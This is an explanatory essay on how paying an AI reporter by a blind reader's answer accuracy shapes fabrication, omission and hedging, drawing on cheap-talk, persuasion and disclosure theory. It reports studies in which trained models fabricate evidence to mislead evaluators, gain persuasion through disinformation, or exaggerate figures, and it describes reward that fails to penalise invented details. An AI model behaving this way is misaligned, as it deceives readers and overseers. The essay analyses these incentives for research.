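# Incentives for fabrication when reporters are paid by their audience's accuracy

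## A reporter, a reader and a payment that depends on the reader's answers

People increasingly rely on AI systems for accounts of things they have not looked at themselves, such as a long contract, a chart or the recording of a meeting. To train a model to write good accounts, developers need a way to score them. The older way is to compare the model's text with one that a human wrote, but a photograph has many good descriptions, and the human ones leave things out or get them wrong. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups instead began giving the model's account to a reader who cannot see the original, asking that reader questions about the original, and rewarding the model when the answers are right.

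This kind of training is appealing because it favours descriptions that include details the reader may be asked about. A description that skips the umbrella doesn't help with a question about the umbrella's colour. But the score measures what the reader learns, and does not directly measure whether each sentence is true or whether the model had any basis for writing it. A sentence with no basis can still lead the reader to a right answer, or go untested because no question touches on it. Economists have long studied games in which an informed party advises an uninformed one, and their results bear on how this payment affects whether reporters leave things out, admit doubt or invent plausible details.

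### How the arrangement works

Training repeats the same four steps over and over.

1. A model, the reporter, receives a source: a picture, a document, a series of data.
2. The reporter writes a report on it.
3. The reader, usually another language model, receives the report and a set of questions about the source, but never the source itself.
4. A program compares the reader's answers with an answer key and pays the reporter the share that match.

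Under the reader-accuracy reward, the reporter earns the fraction of questions the reader gets right, so 7 out of 10 earns 0.7. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained an image describer this way. Close variants exist for other sources. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) trained a model whose running summaries serve as another model's memory, and natural language autoencoders put a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it works) into words.

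A small case makes the numbers concrete. A model describes a photograph of a café. Going by what it sees, it is 60% sure that the umbrella on the terrace is blue and 40% sure that it is red. There is also a menu board by the door, which the model cannot read, because the board is a blur at the resolution the model receives. Whoever wrote the questions had the full-size photograph and knows what the board lists. Each question offers four options, so a reader who learns nothing from the report guesses, and is right 25% of the time. If the report calls the umbrella blue and the reader believes it, the reader answers "blue" and is right 60% of the time. (This assumes that the model's confidence is well calibrated: among photographs that leave it 60% sure of blue, 60% really do show a blue umbrella.)

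A reporter that says nothing about a point still earns that 25%, so any gain from speaking must be measured against it. Designers can change this baseline. *Closing the Verification Loop* (2026) describes an audio captioner whose reader can also answer "not given". Only answers that match the key count, so when the key holds a real answer, the captioner earns nothing if the reader picks "not given", whereas a blind guess would sometimes have been right.

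### What training does with the payment

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a program scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In one common version, the algorithm samples a group of reports on the same source, compares each report's reward with the group's average, and makes the above-average reports more likely and the others less likely. Because the adjustment applies to the whole report, it reinforces accurate details that helped the reader, invented details that helped, and invented details that had no effect but appeared in a good report.

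Left to itself, this kind of training can pull a model towards strange text that scores well for the wrong reasons. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, a charge for drifting away from the starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from the standard objective: maximise the average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence, where a larger β means harder optimisation. The best possible solution has a simple form:

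new probability of a report = starting probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the only question about the café is the umbrella's colour, and the starting model calls the umbrella blue in half of its reports and leaves the colour out of the other half. Averaged over the many photographs that look like this one to the model, saying "blue" earns 0.60 and leaving the colour out earns 0.25. With β at 4, the two kinds of report get factors of about 11.0 and 2.7, and the share that say "blue" rises from 50% to about 80%. With β at 20, the share is over 99%.

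Training of this kind reweights the outputs the starting model already produces. Shapira and colleagues prove that a trait becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(β × reward) among those outputs. They study flattery, but the theorem covers any trait with a bounded score, including whether an output contains an invented detail. For a yes-or-no trait, the size of the shift also depends on how evenly the starting model's outputs are split between those with the trait and those without it. If the model never invents menu items, there are no such outputs for the reward to make more common. The theorem describes an ideal optimum, which practical algorithms only approximate.

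### Games, best responses and equilibria

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry defines a game as a situation in which at least one agent can do as well as possible only by anticipating how others will respond. The agents are called players, and a strategy is a player's full plan of play. The reporter's strategy specifies a report for every possible source, and the reader's strategy specifies an answer for every possible combination of report and question. A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

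This vocabulary doesn't presuppose minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calling an action "chosen" implies only that an alternative was available, not that there was any deliberation. We can therefore use game theory to describe trained models without deciding what, if anything, they think.

An equilibrium can be a bad outcome even when the players want the same thing. In a game called Hi-lo, two players each pick high or low. They get 10 each if both pick high, 1 each if both pick low, and nothing if their picks differ. Both-low is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Similarly, a reporter can choose colour words at random while the reader ignores them. Neither gains by changing alone, because accurate colours don't help a reader who ignores them, and the reader learns nothing from random ones.

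How much of this applies depends on whether the reader learns. A frozen reader's weights stay fixed, so training the reporter is a search for the best response to the reader's fixed behavior. A co-trained reader changes along with the reporter, so it matters which equilibrium the pair settles into.

### Omissions, hedges and unsupported claims

An omission leaves out something the reporter saw. A hedge is wording that conveys doubt or keeps several possibilities open, as in "the umbrella is blue or perhaps red". A false claim does not match the world. An unsupported claim has no basis in the source, whether or not it is true. A plausible fabrication is an unsupported claim that the report presents as something observed and that general knowledge makes likely. For example, "the board lists cappuccino" sounds right because most café menus list it.

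A claim can be true even if a given reference text doesn't support it. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish a reference that contradicts a claim from one that merely fails to support it, which is a weaker condition. A test of faithfulness flags an answer if any claim in it lacks support in the reference. A test of factual correctness flags it only if some claim contradicts the reference or is a specific statement that turns out to be untrue. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference is therefore flagged only by the faithfulness test. On 900 question–answer pairs with human labels for factual correctness, automatic judges instructed to check faithfulness tended to flag correct answers as hallucinations, and rewording the instruction brought most of them closer to the human labels.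 Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right test for summaries, which are meant to convey a given source. A description of a photograph is also meant to convey a given source.

The café supplies some hard cases.

| Sentence in the report | What the full-size photograph shows | True? | Supported by what the model saw? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The menu board lists cappuccino." | The board does list it | Yes | No | A lucky guess, stated as seen: plausible fabrication |
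| "The menu board lists cappuccino." | The board lists only wine | No | No | Plausible fabrication, and false |
| "A dog is asleep under a chair." | A rolled-up brown coat | No | No, though a real shape prompted it | Misperception |
| "Two tables stand empty." | Two empty tables and twelve full ones | Yes | Yes | A true report that misleads by omission |

The lucky guess makes fabrication hard to measure, because a checker with the full-size photograph would pass it and a checker with the model's blurred copy would not. The misperception is also a problem because it looks just like an invention on the page. The unhedged sentence "the umbrella is blue" fits none of the rows. The photograph gives some support for it, but less than the wording implies, so the sentence is overconfident rather than fabricated.

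Other papers define fabrication differently. The judging instructions in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reserve "factual fabrication" for cases such as a nonexistent event or an invented quotation, and classify a merely wrong date or number as a "factual contradiction". The standard is knowledge of the world rather than a particular source. Rates of "fabrication" from different studies may therefore not measure the same thing.

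None of these terms implies an intention. Lying does under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), which requires the speaker to believe the statement is false and intend the listener to believe it. A sincere speaker can therefore say something false, and a liar can say something true by accident, like the prisoner in the entry's example from a Sartre story, who invents a hiding place for a comrade and happens to name the right one. The definition excludes omissions and palters, which are true statements made to mislead. *Lying, deception, and related concepts* also makes intention part of deception, which it defines roughly as intentionally causing false beliefs. "Fabrication" here describes a relation between a text and its source. Calling the dog a "sincere" mistake likewise means only that the sentence matches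 what the model's processing of the picture produced.

### Three ways to pay a reporter

Developers could also pay for the truth of each sentence, or for the reader's approval, and both payments pull in directions of their own.

A checker that pays for truth splits the report into single claims, tests each one and pays according to the share that hold up. In the café example, this favours saying less. "A café terrace with an umbrella" scores full marks, while naming the colour adds a claim with a 40% chance of being wrong. The reader-accuracy reward favours naming the colour, because "blue" earns 60% on the colour question and silence earns 25%. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), a model trained with a reward for factual precision alone wrote much shorter, less detailed answers. Adding a reward for detail led to irrelevant facts. Asked who Leon Wildes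 is, a model in an early experiment replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a reward that includes a relevance term. The factuality term outweighs it, so the reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims. Paying for true sentences also fails to penalise the true but misleading mention of two empty tables. A reader asked how busy the café is would probably answer wrongly, which would lower the reader-accuracy reward.

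A judge approves a report if it seems good on reading, which is dangerous when the judge cannot check everything in it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long passages, using a reward learned from human preferences. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to judge each answer. After training, they approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, though the answers were barely more correct, and the evaluators' error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. The model had learned, among other things, to pick or fabricate evidence for wrong answers. The model was small even for 2024, but the mechanism does not depend on size.

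Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded responses from three large sets of human choices and found that people preferred the more agreeable response only somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margin was often largest where the user was right, so approval does not simply reward flattery. Flattery is hardly the problem in the café, where a judge who has only the report cannot tell a menu that the model read from one that it made up, and may well prefer the fuller description.

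The reader-accuracy reward avoids that trap because the answer key comes from the source, so a charming report earns nothing extra if the reader's answers are wrong. But the reward measures something closer to coverage than to truth. *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures that show the difference. Completeness is the number of facts that the image and the caption share, divided by the number of facts in the image. Correctness is the same shared number divided by the number of facts in the caption. An invented detail adds to the facts in the caption, which lowers correctness but doesn't change completeness. Reader accuracy estimates completeness, and only on the facts that the questions test. If no question concerns the menu board and the reader's other answers stay the same, a reporter who invents a list of coffees earns exactly as much as one who calls the board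 unreadable.

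## What shared payoffs guarantee, and what paying for belief changes

A reporter paid by the share of answers its reader gets right gains only when the reader does. Game theory shows what this shared payoff guarantees, and what changes when the informed party profits from what the other party believes or does, regardless of whether the other party is right.

### Advice from a biased adviser

Cheap talk is communication in which messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff and nobody can verify them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model. A sender learns a number and sends a message about it, and a receiver then picks an action that affects them both. In this report, the reporter is the sender and the reader is the receiver.

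In the textbook version, the number is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The reader wants the action to match the number, while the reporter wants it to be higher than the number by a fixed amount b. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and their own ideal. For example, the number could be the share of the café's tables in use, and the reporter could work for an owner who wants the place to sound a little busier than it is.

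This conflict rules out exact, honest figures. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a small example with four possible values (0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4) and a bias of 3/16. If the reader believed every figure, a reporter who saw 0 would say 1/4, because that would put the reader's action 1/16 from the reporter's ideal instead of 3/16. The reader can work this out, so they have no reason to believe the figures.

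Vagueness does survive, because in every equilibrium the reporter divides the range into intervals and conveys only which interval the number lies in. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021) repaired errors in the original proof, but the theorem still holds. With b at 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has two intervals, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1. A reader who hears "quiet" picks the midpoint of the lower interval, 0.13, and one who hears "busy" picks the midpoint of the upper, 0.63. A reporter who sees exactly 0.26 would like the reader to pick 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both picks, and so doesn't care which word to use. Below 0.26 the reporter prefers "quiet" and above it "busy", so nobody gains by switching.

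The same reasoning determines the intervals for any bias. At each boundary, the boundary value plus b must lie halfway between the midpoints of the two neighbouring intervals, so each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. Since the lengths must add up to 1, a smaller bias leaves room for more intervals, and closer interests therefore allow more informative talk. There can be at most seven intervals when b is 0.01, four at 0.04, three at 0.08 and two at 0.12. When b is 0.25 or more, there is only one interval, and the report conveys no information.

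### What happens when the interests coincide

When b is zero, full revelation is an equilibrium. If the reporter states the number exactly and the reader acts on it, the reader takes the action that is ideal for both of them, so neither could do better by changing anything. Wolitzky notes that the two payoffs needn't be identical, as long as both parties rank the possible actions the same way in every state of the world.

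The reader-accuracy reward meets this condition on the questions it covers, because a right answer is the best outcome for both reporter and reader. When the reporter is unsure, full revelation means conveying what it knows. At the café, it would convey that the umbrella has a 60% probability of being blue and that the menu board is a blur.

Wanting the same answer as the reader in some states is not enough to make a reporter informative. *Information Design in Cheap Talk* (Lyu and Suen, 2022) studies a sender who chooses what to find out and can then say anything about it. In its model, what matters is how each party's payoffs vary with the state. For example, a reporter might earn a commission whenever the reader answers "blue", and double that if the umbrella is really red. When the umbrella is blue, the reporter and the reader want the same answer. But the reporter will say "blue" in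 either case, so the reader learns nothing. Under the reader-accuracy reward, the reporter's payoff from each answer varies with the state exactly as the reader's does.

The result has two limits, and the first is that full revelation is only one of many equilibria. Cheap talk also always has a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the reader ignores them, as with the random colour words described earlier. Economists usually expect people to do better than that. Sobel and Crawford show that, under some further assumptions, both parties would choose the equilibrium with the most intervals if asked before the reporter learns the number. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason. If players must use monotonic strategies, roughly meaning that higher numbers go with higher messages and higher messages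 with higher actions, only one equilibrium survives the repeated removal of dominated strategies, and it is informative. Players who keep best-responding to each other also converge to it. However, requiring monotonic strategies partly assumes this result, since it gives the messages an order before anyone has spoken.

The other limit is that shared payoffs can ensure a report is informative without ensuring that its words are literally true. Suppose the reporter swaps "blue" and "red" throughout an informative equilibrium, and the reader interprets them accordingly. Everyone earns what they earned before, so this is also an equilibrium. The same holds for any one-to-one relabelling of reports. A reporter and reader who share such a code could use "the board lists cappuccino" to mean that the board is unreadable. The sentence would be false or unsupported as written, but the reader would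 be perfectly informed.

Something outside the payoffs has to tie words to their usual meanings. Wolitzky describes one proposal, in which the reporter has a small chance of speaking literally and the reader has a small chance of taking messages literally. Another gives the reporter a small penalty for lying. If strategies are also monotonic, either assumption helps select the more informative equilibria. A frozen reader that learned English from ordinary text has a similar effect in training, because a reporter that swapped its colour words would get wrong answers back. A reader that learns alongside the reporter ties words to their usual meanings less firmly.

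### Whether learning finds the informative equilibrium

An equilibrium is a point where play could settle, but a training run may never reach it. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) proved results about where training leads for a simple reinforcement learner in a version of the Sobel and Crawford game with a finite list of possible numbers. The learner keeps a table of running estimates of what each message earns for each number. It mostly sends the message with the highest estimate for the current number and occasionally tries one at random. The reader knows the learner's current habits and always responds to them as well as possible.

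When interests coincide, babbling is unstable. Suppose the learner happens to start using one message slightly more often when the café is nearly empty. The reader then lowers its guess a little when it sees that message. Sending the message now gives the learner a higher payoff than before when the café is nearly empty and a lower one when it is full, so the learner uses it even more selectively. The reader lowers its guess further, and the message comes to mean that the café is nearly empty.

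Calvano and colleagues prove that if learning settles, it almost surely settles on a policy worth at least a certain minimum, whatever the starting point. On their scale, 0 is the parties' payoff without any useful message and 1 is their payoff under full revelation. The minimum is 0.98 with 21 possible numbers and approaches 1 as the list of numbers grows. In simulations, runs that began with babbling ended between 0.980 and 0.995, and those that began with full revelation ended between 0.985 and 0.997.

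None of those runs ended at exactly 1, even the ones that started there, because of the random experiments. Since any message might be an experiment, the reader moves its guess towards the average, and the reporter can then gain by exaggerating. Over time, neighbouring numbers near the two ends of the range come to share a message. When the simulated learner reduced its randomness very slowly, it nearly always reached full revelation.

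With a biased reporter, learning never settles. The reporter keeps inflating its messages, the reader keeps adjusting, and the meanings drift upwards in a cycle. In simulations, this shifting language was still more informative than the best equilibrium in the original theory, and both parties earned more. Reducing randomness slowly had helped when interests coincided, but it hurt the reporter when they didn't.

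Calvano and colleagues also ran two kinds of variation that are relevant to the problem of codes. In one, some readers take messages at face value. In the other, the reporter is penalized slightly for departing from a natural vocabulary. The simulated learner settled on the natural vocabulary in both.

These results support the idea that reward alone can produce informative talk, but they come from a table of 21 numbers, which is much simpler than a language model. The theory also requires the reader to adapt faster than the reporter. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a slower reader would lead to less informative talk, and possibly to babbling. If the reader is frozen, its starting habits determine the outcome. If it already understands colour words, a reporter can be rewarded for using them accurately right away. If it ignores some part of a report, no amount of training on its answers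 will make the reporter put useful information there.

### A prosecutor who wants convictions

So far the reporter has cared about how close the reader comes to some target. Suppose instead that it wants the reader to reach a particular conclusion. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, ask how much such a reporter can gain when the reader is fully rational. In their model, the reporter commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal. Their example is a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run but is legally required to report the outcome fully and honestly.

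The judge knows that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge wants the just verdict, and the prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of guilt. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. A perfect investigation leads the judge to convict only the 30 who are guilty.

The prosecutor can do better with a flawed investigation. The best one for the prosecutor returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 3/7 of the innocent ones, which is another 30 people. When the judge hears "guilty", the chance of guilt is therefore exactly one half. This leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and in the model an indifferent judge convicts, so 60 defendants are convicted.

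| Investigation, per 100 defendants | Convictions | Just verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| The one that suits the prosecutor best | 60 | 70 |
| A perfect one | 30 | 100 |

The judge knows exactly how the investigation works, and the prosecutor never misreports a result. Even so, the judge convicts twice as many defendants as with a perfect investigation, and does no better than with no evidence. The 30 guilty defendants whom the judge would have wrongly acquitted without evidence are now convicted, but so are 30 innocent ones.

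If the same prosecutor earned a fee for each just verdict, they would choose the perfect investigation, and all 100 verdicts would be just. Now suppose a fraction w of the fee depends on just verdicts and the rest on convictions. The flawed investigation then earns 0.6 + 0.1w on average and the perfect one earns 0.3 + 0.7w, so the prosecutor keeps running the flawed one until w passes one half. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that in some persuasion games, bringing the parties' preferences closer together reduces the amount of information the sender reveals. A developer who adds reader accuracy to a reward for sales therefore can't assume that giving accuracy more weight will always make the reports more informative.

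### Why accuracy rewards information

The difference between the two fees comes from the shape of the payoffs. If p is the judge's probability that the defendant is guilty, convicting is right with probability p and acquitting with probability 1 − p, so the judge's best expected accuracy is max(p, 1 − p). Plotted against p, this is a V with height 1 at both ends and 1/2 in the middle.

Evidence can raise or lower p, but if the judge updates correctly, the new beliefs average out to the old one. With the prosecutor's favourite investigation, p becomes 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%, so the average is still 0.3. A V is convex, meaning that a straight line joining any two points on it never passes below the curve. The judge's average accuracy after seeing evidence lies on such a line, at the point where p equals the starting belief, so it can't be lower than the accuracy without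 evidence.

Information can also leave average accuracy unchanged. The prosecutor's investigation moves the judge's belief to either 0 or 0.5, both on the straight left arm of the V, so average accuracy stays at 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Evidence raises average accuracy here only if it sometimes moves the judge's belief above 0.5. An investigation that left the judge 90% sure of guilt in a quarter of cases and 10% sure in the rest would raise accuracy to 90%. A reporter paid by the judge's accuracy therefore never loses on average by providing information, but gains nothing from information that leaves the judge's best answer unchanged.

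The argument also holds for more than two verdicts. With the café's four options, the reader's best accuracy is the largest of four probabilities, which is also a convex function of belief. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) generalises the point using proper scoring rules, which score stated probabilities so that honest ones earn the best expected score. It proves that every decision problem has a proper scoring rule that gives each piece of information the same value as it has in that problem. Each such rule is derived from a convex function.

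Kamenica and Gentzkow similarly prove that full disclosure is optimal for a sender whose payoff is convex in the receiver's belief, and that no disclosure is optimal when the payoff is concave. The prosecutor's payoff for convictions is neither, because it is 0 when p is below one half and 1 otherwise. The best investigation moves the belief from 0.3 to either 0, where the payoff is 0, or one half, where it is 1. A straight line between those two points has a height of 0.6 at the starting belief of 0.3, and that is the conviction rate.

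The prosecutor's ability to commit matters because without it a judge would have to wonder whether a report of "guilty" was honest. Commitment matters less for a reporter paid according to the reader's accuracy, because full revelation is both the best policy the reporter could commit to and an equilibrium without commitment.

### Language models that profit from belief

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to win over simulated audiences. Modest gains in persuasion came with much larger rises in falsehood. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In simulated elections, vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. The deception appeared even when the models were explicitly instructed to stay truthful. These figures are increases over a baseline, so they don't measure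 how common deception was, and a large percentage increase can start from a small base.

A model writing an advertisement can say anything, unlike Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who needed a carefully designed investigation because the law forbade false reports and the judge understood the odds. Fabrication is much easier when the audience believes some of what it reads. None of these payments depends on the correct answer, so none is reduced when the audience ends up wrong.

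Training seems to matter here, because describing a biased payoff to a model has a different effect. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play the Sobel and Crawford game. A prompt gave each model the number, the bias and the payoff rule, and the model wrote a message. With no bias, every model reported the number exactly. With a bias, the models typically stated the number plus the bias, instead of the vague intervals the theory predicts. Given the number 0.50 and a bias of 0.12, a model following this pattern would write "0.62".

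On a scale where 1 is full revelation, informativeness fell only from 0.96 at the smallest bias to 0.82 at the largest. In the most informative equilibrium, it would have fallen from 0.53 to 0.18. These averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format too often. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

The report "0.62" is false, but a reader who knows the reporter's habit can subtract 0.12 and recover the true number exactly. A reader who takes the figure at face value believes what the biased reporter wants. Hasani Balyani and colleagues scored the messages with a program that corrects for such habits, fitted to each model's past messages. Exaggeration gains nothing against that program, and the reporter's average loss is the bias squared, or 0.0144. Using the two vague intervals instead would have raised the loss to about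 0.05. The payoff thus gave the models no reason to be vague, and the researchers accept that their results don't show what the models would do if vagueness increased their payoff. Nobody trained the models on this payoff either, so the benchmark describes their habits before reward could change them.

### Contracts that pay a share of the gain

Organisations that hire experts face a similar problem, because they can't check what the expert knows and can pay only according to what happens afterwards. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a firm that asks an expert which action to take and what will happen if the firm takes it. The firm follows the advice, observes the result and pays by a formula. The formulas that make honesty the expert's best policy, they find, are essentially those that give or sell the expert shares in the firm's gain.

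Paying for accurate predictions as well can lead the expert to give bad advice. Suppose the best action leads to one of four equally likely outcomes, while a bad action leads to one poor outcome for certain. Under the Brier score, a common proper scoring rule, an honest forecast earns 0.25 on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one. The expert does better by recommending the bad action because its result is easier to predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a formula that never rewards bad advice can give the expert strict incentives only to recommend the best action and to report accurately how much the firm should expect to gain from it. The expert has no positive reason to get any other detail of the forecast right.

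The reader-accuracy reward resembles a share contract because the reporter earns a fixed share of the reader's score. It has the same strength as such contracts, and a similar weakness with details that don't affect the score.

Predictions cause difficulty because the firm sees only the outcome of the action it took, so the advice determines what gets tested. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) distinguishes the easier case, where the payment depends on an outcome that the advice can't influence. An expert can then do no better than to advise faithfully, whether or not anyone follows the advice. An answer key is such an outcome, because the umbrella has the same colour regardless of what is in the report. Developers who train on questions can therefore score stated probabilities as well as answers without facing the firm's problem, unless the reader uses the report to choose an action and the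 developers can observe only that action's outcome.

Share contracts also lead experts to do too little work. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* that an expert who receives only a fraction of the gain values information less than the firm does. If a piece of research would cost the expert 3 and bring the firm 10, it is worth doing, but an expert with a 25% share would receive only 2.5 for it and would leave it undone. If developers penalize a trained reporter for long reports or long reasoning, a small weight on reader accuracy could likewise make it skip details that readers would have found useful.

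### What must hold for a trained reporter

Carrying the guarantee from the theory to a trained model takes four premises.

1. The reader used in training resembles the real one. A language model that has read thousands of café menus needs less help than a person, or different help.
2. The questions resemble what real readers need to know. A reporter whose training never asked about the menu board has no common interest with a hungry customer there.
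3. The answer key is right. Suppose whoever wrote the key couldn't read the board either and assumed that it listed cappuccino. The reward would then favour reports that make the same assumption.
4. The reader interprets reports well. The convexity argument assumes a reader who gives each statement the weight it deserves and then picks the best answer. A reader who takes every confident sentence as certain can end up worse off with more information.

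The last premise can fail without anyone noticing, as Hasani Balyani and colleagues discovered with their own scoring program. In one part of their study, the prompt told the models how many intervals the theory predicts. At the smallest bias, GPT-5.5 then stated the exact seven-interval partition in 80% of its 200 messages. The program took the first number in each message, so it read "Interval 7" as 7 and a range from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51, and placed both on the same scale. The model's informativeness score was 0.17. After the researchers changed the program to distinguish the formats, the same messages scored 0.54. A reporter trained with the first version of the program as its reader would have received very little reward for a nearly perfect account.

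## Omission: what disclosure games explain and what a length limit explains

A report can mislead without saying anything false, as the café description did when it mentioned two empty tables and left out twelve full ones. Economists have studied such omissions since the early 1980s, mostly those by sellers and company managers who want others to think well of what they offer. A reporter paid for its reader's accuracy has no such motive. It still has to leave things out because the report's length is limited, but it omits different things than a seller or manager would.

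### Why silence unravels

In a disclosure game, the sender may withhold evidence but can't forge it. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, but only the seller knows the exact number. The seller may leave the label blank or write something vague like "at least three", but anything written on it must be true.

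A seller with even one apple would have written "at least one" and charged more, so a buyer can infer that a blank label means an empty box. "At least six" means exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst that the label allows, so the seller does best to state the true number.

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* breaks this process, which economists call unravelling, into steps. Suppose students' grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and each student can show employers a transcript or keep it private. If only students with 3.8 or more show theirs, the others average 2.9, and employers will assume 2.9 for anyone who doesn't show one. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by showing theirs. Once they do, the remaining students average 2.45, so those between 2.45 and 2.9 show theirs too. The gap between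 the remaining students' average and 2.0 halves each round, until only a student with exactly 2.0 has nothing to gain from showing a transcript.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version for a salesman on commission who holds several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can always show everything, so the buyer's estimate of the product is never lower than the data justify. But the buyer understands how the salesman behaves, so the buyer's estimates must be right on average. Since no product's estimate is too low, none can be too high either. The salesman therefore reveals everything that matters to the buyer.

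This works only if the buyer pays attention. In another equilibrium, the buyer ignores every report and the salesman reports nothing useful, much like babbling in cheap talk. Milgrom excludes it by requiring the buyer to act sensibly on any report that arrives. The buyer must also be able to tell when something is missing, which amounts to verifying the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know".

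### Costs and missing evidence

Real sellers withhold a lot of information, and economists have two standard explanations. One is that disclosure is costly. Suppose a café owner has a hygiene score, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and earns more the higher customers believe the score to be. Posting a certified copy costs 0.1, in the same units as the customers' estimate. Owners with scores below 0.2 stay silent. Their scores average 0.1, so customers assume 0.1 when they see no certificate. An owner with a score of exactly 0.2 gets 0.1 either way, since posting brings an estimate of 0.2 and costs 0.1.

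This is a simple case of the cost model that Smith attributes to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). With evenly spread scores, the threshold is twice the cost, and at a cost of 0.5 nobody posts. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, cites a later result of Verrecchia's in which more precise information lowers the threshold, because withholding it does the firm more harm. Customers' estimates average out to the true average with or without certificates, so owners as a group would be better off if they could all commit to never posting and save the fees.

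A disclosure cost isn't always enough to keep some senders silent. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that when very bad values are likely enough, there may be no equilibrium in which some senders disclose and others don't, even if the cost is positive.

The other explanation is that the sender may have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. In the model Smith presents, investors can't distinguish a manager with bad news from one with no news, and a manager with no news can't prove it.

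Suppose that posting is free but half of all cafés have never had an inspection. Owners with scores below some threshold T keep quiet and pass for uninspected. The silent cafés are then a mixture. Half of all cafés have no score, and these average 0.5. A further share of 0.5 × T have a score and hide it, and these average T/2. An owner at the threshold must be indifferent between posting and hiding, so T has to equal the average over all silent cafés:

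T = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × T × T/2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × T)

This simplifies to T² + 2T − 1 = 0, which gives T = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Out of 100 cafés, 50 have no score, about 21 hide a low one and about 29 post theirs. Customers who see no certificate assume a score of 0.414. That is the correct average for the silent cafés, but it is too high for the ones hiding a score, which average 0.207, and too low, on average, for the uninspected ones.

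Even if only 1% of cafés are uninspected, owners with scores below about 0.09 can hide among them. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, suggest one way to catch a manager who withholds information in this way. If investors learn bad news on their own, and the manager then releases information showing that things aren't as bad as they feared, the manager probably had that information all along.

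### The same café under an accuracy payment

All of these owners stay silent because they gain when customers overestimate them. Suppose instead that an owner loses the square of the difference between the customers' estimate and the true score. If an owner with a score of 0.1 stays silent and customers estimate 0.414, the owner loses about 0.1. Posting the score reduces the loss to zero. Every owner whose score differs from the customers' estimate wants to post it, so in the end the silent cafés are essentially the uninspected ones. Customers assume 0.5 for them, which is correct on average.

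If posting a certificate has a cost, some owners still stay silent. Owners who want to impress customers hide bad scores, whereas owners paid for their customers' accuracy leave out scores that customers would have roughly guessed anyway. Suppose a certificate costs 0.01 and customers assume a score of 0.5 when they don't see one. An owner paid for accuracy then posts only if the score is more than 0.1 away from 0.5, because a smaller error would reduce the owner's pay by less than the certificate costs. The unposted scores run from 0.4 to 0.6 and average 0.5, so the customers' assumption is correct.

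A reporter trained only on reader accuracy therefore has no incentive of its own to suppress unflattering facts. If it does so anyway, the habit probably comes from the starting model or from a question set that rarely covers such facts.

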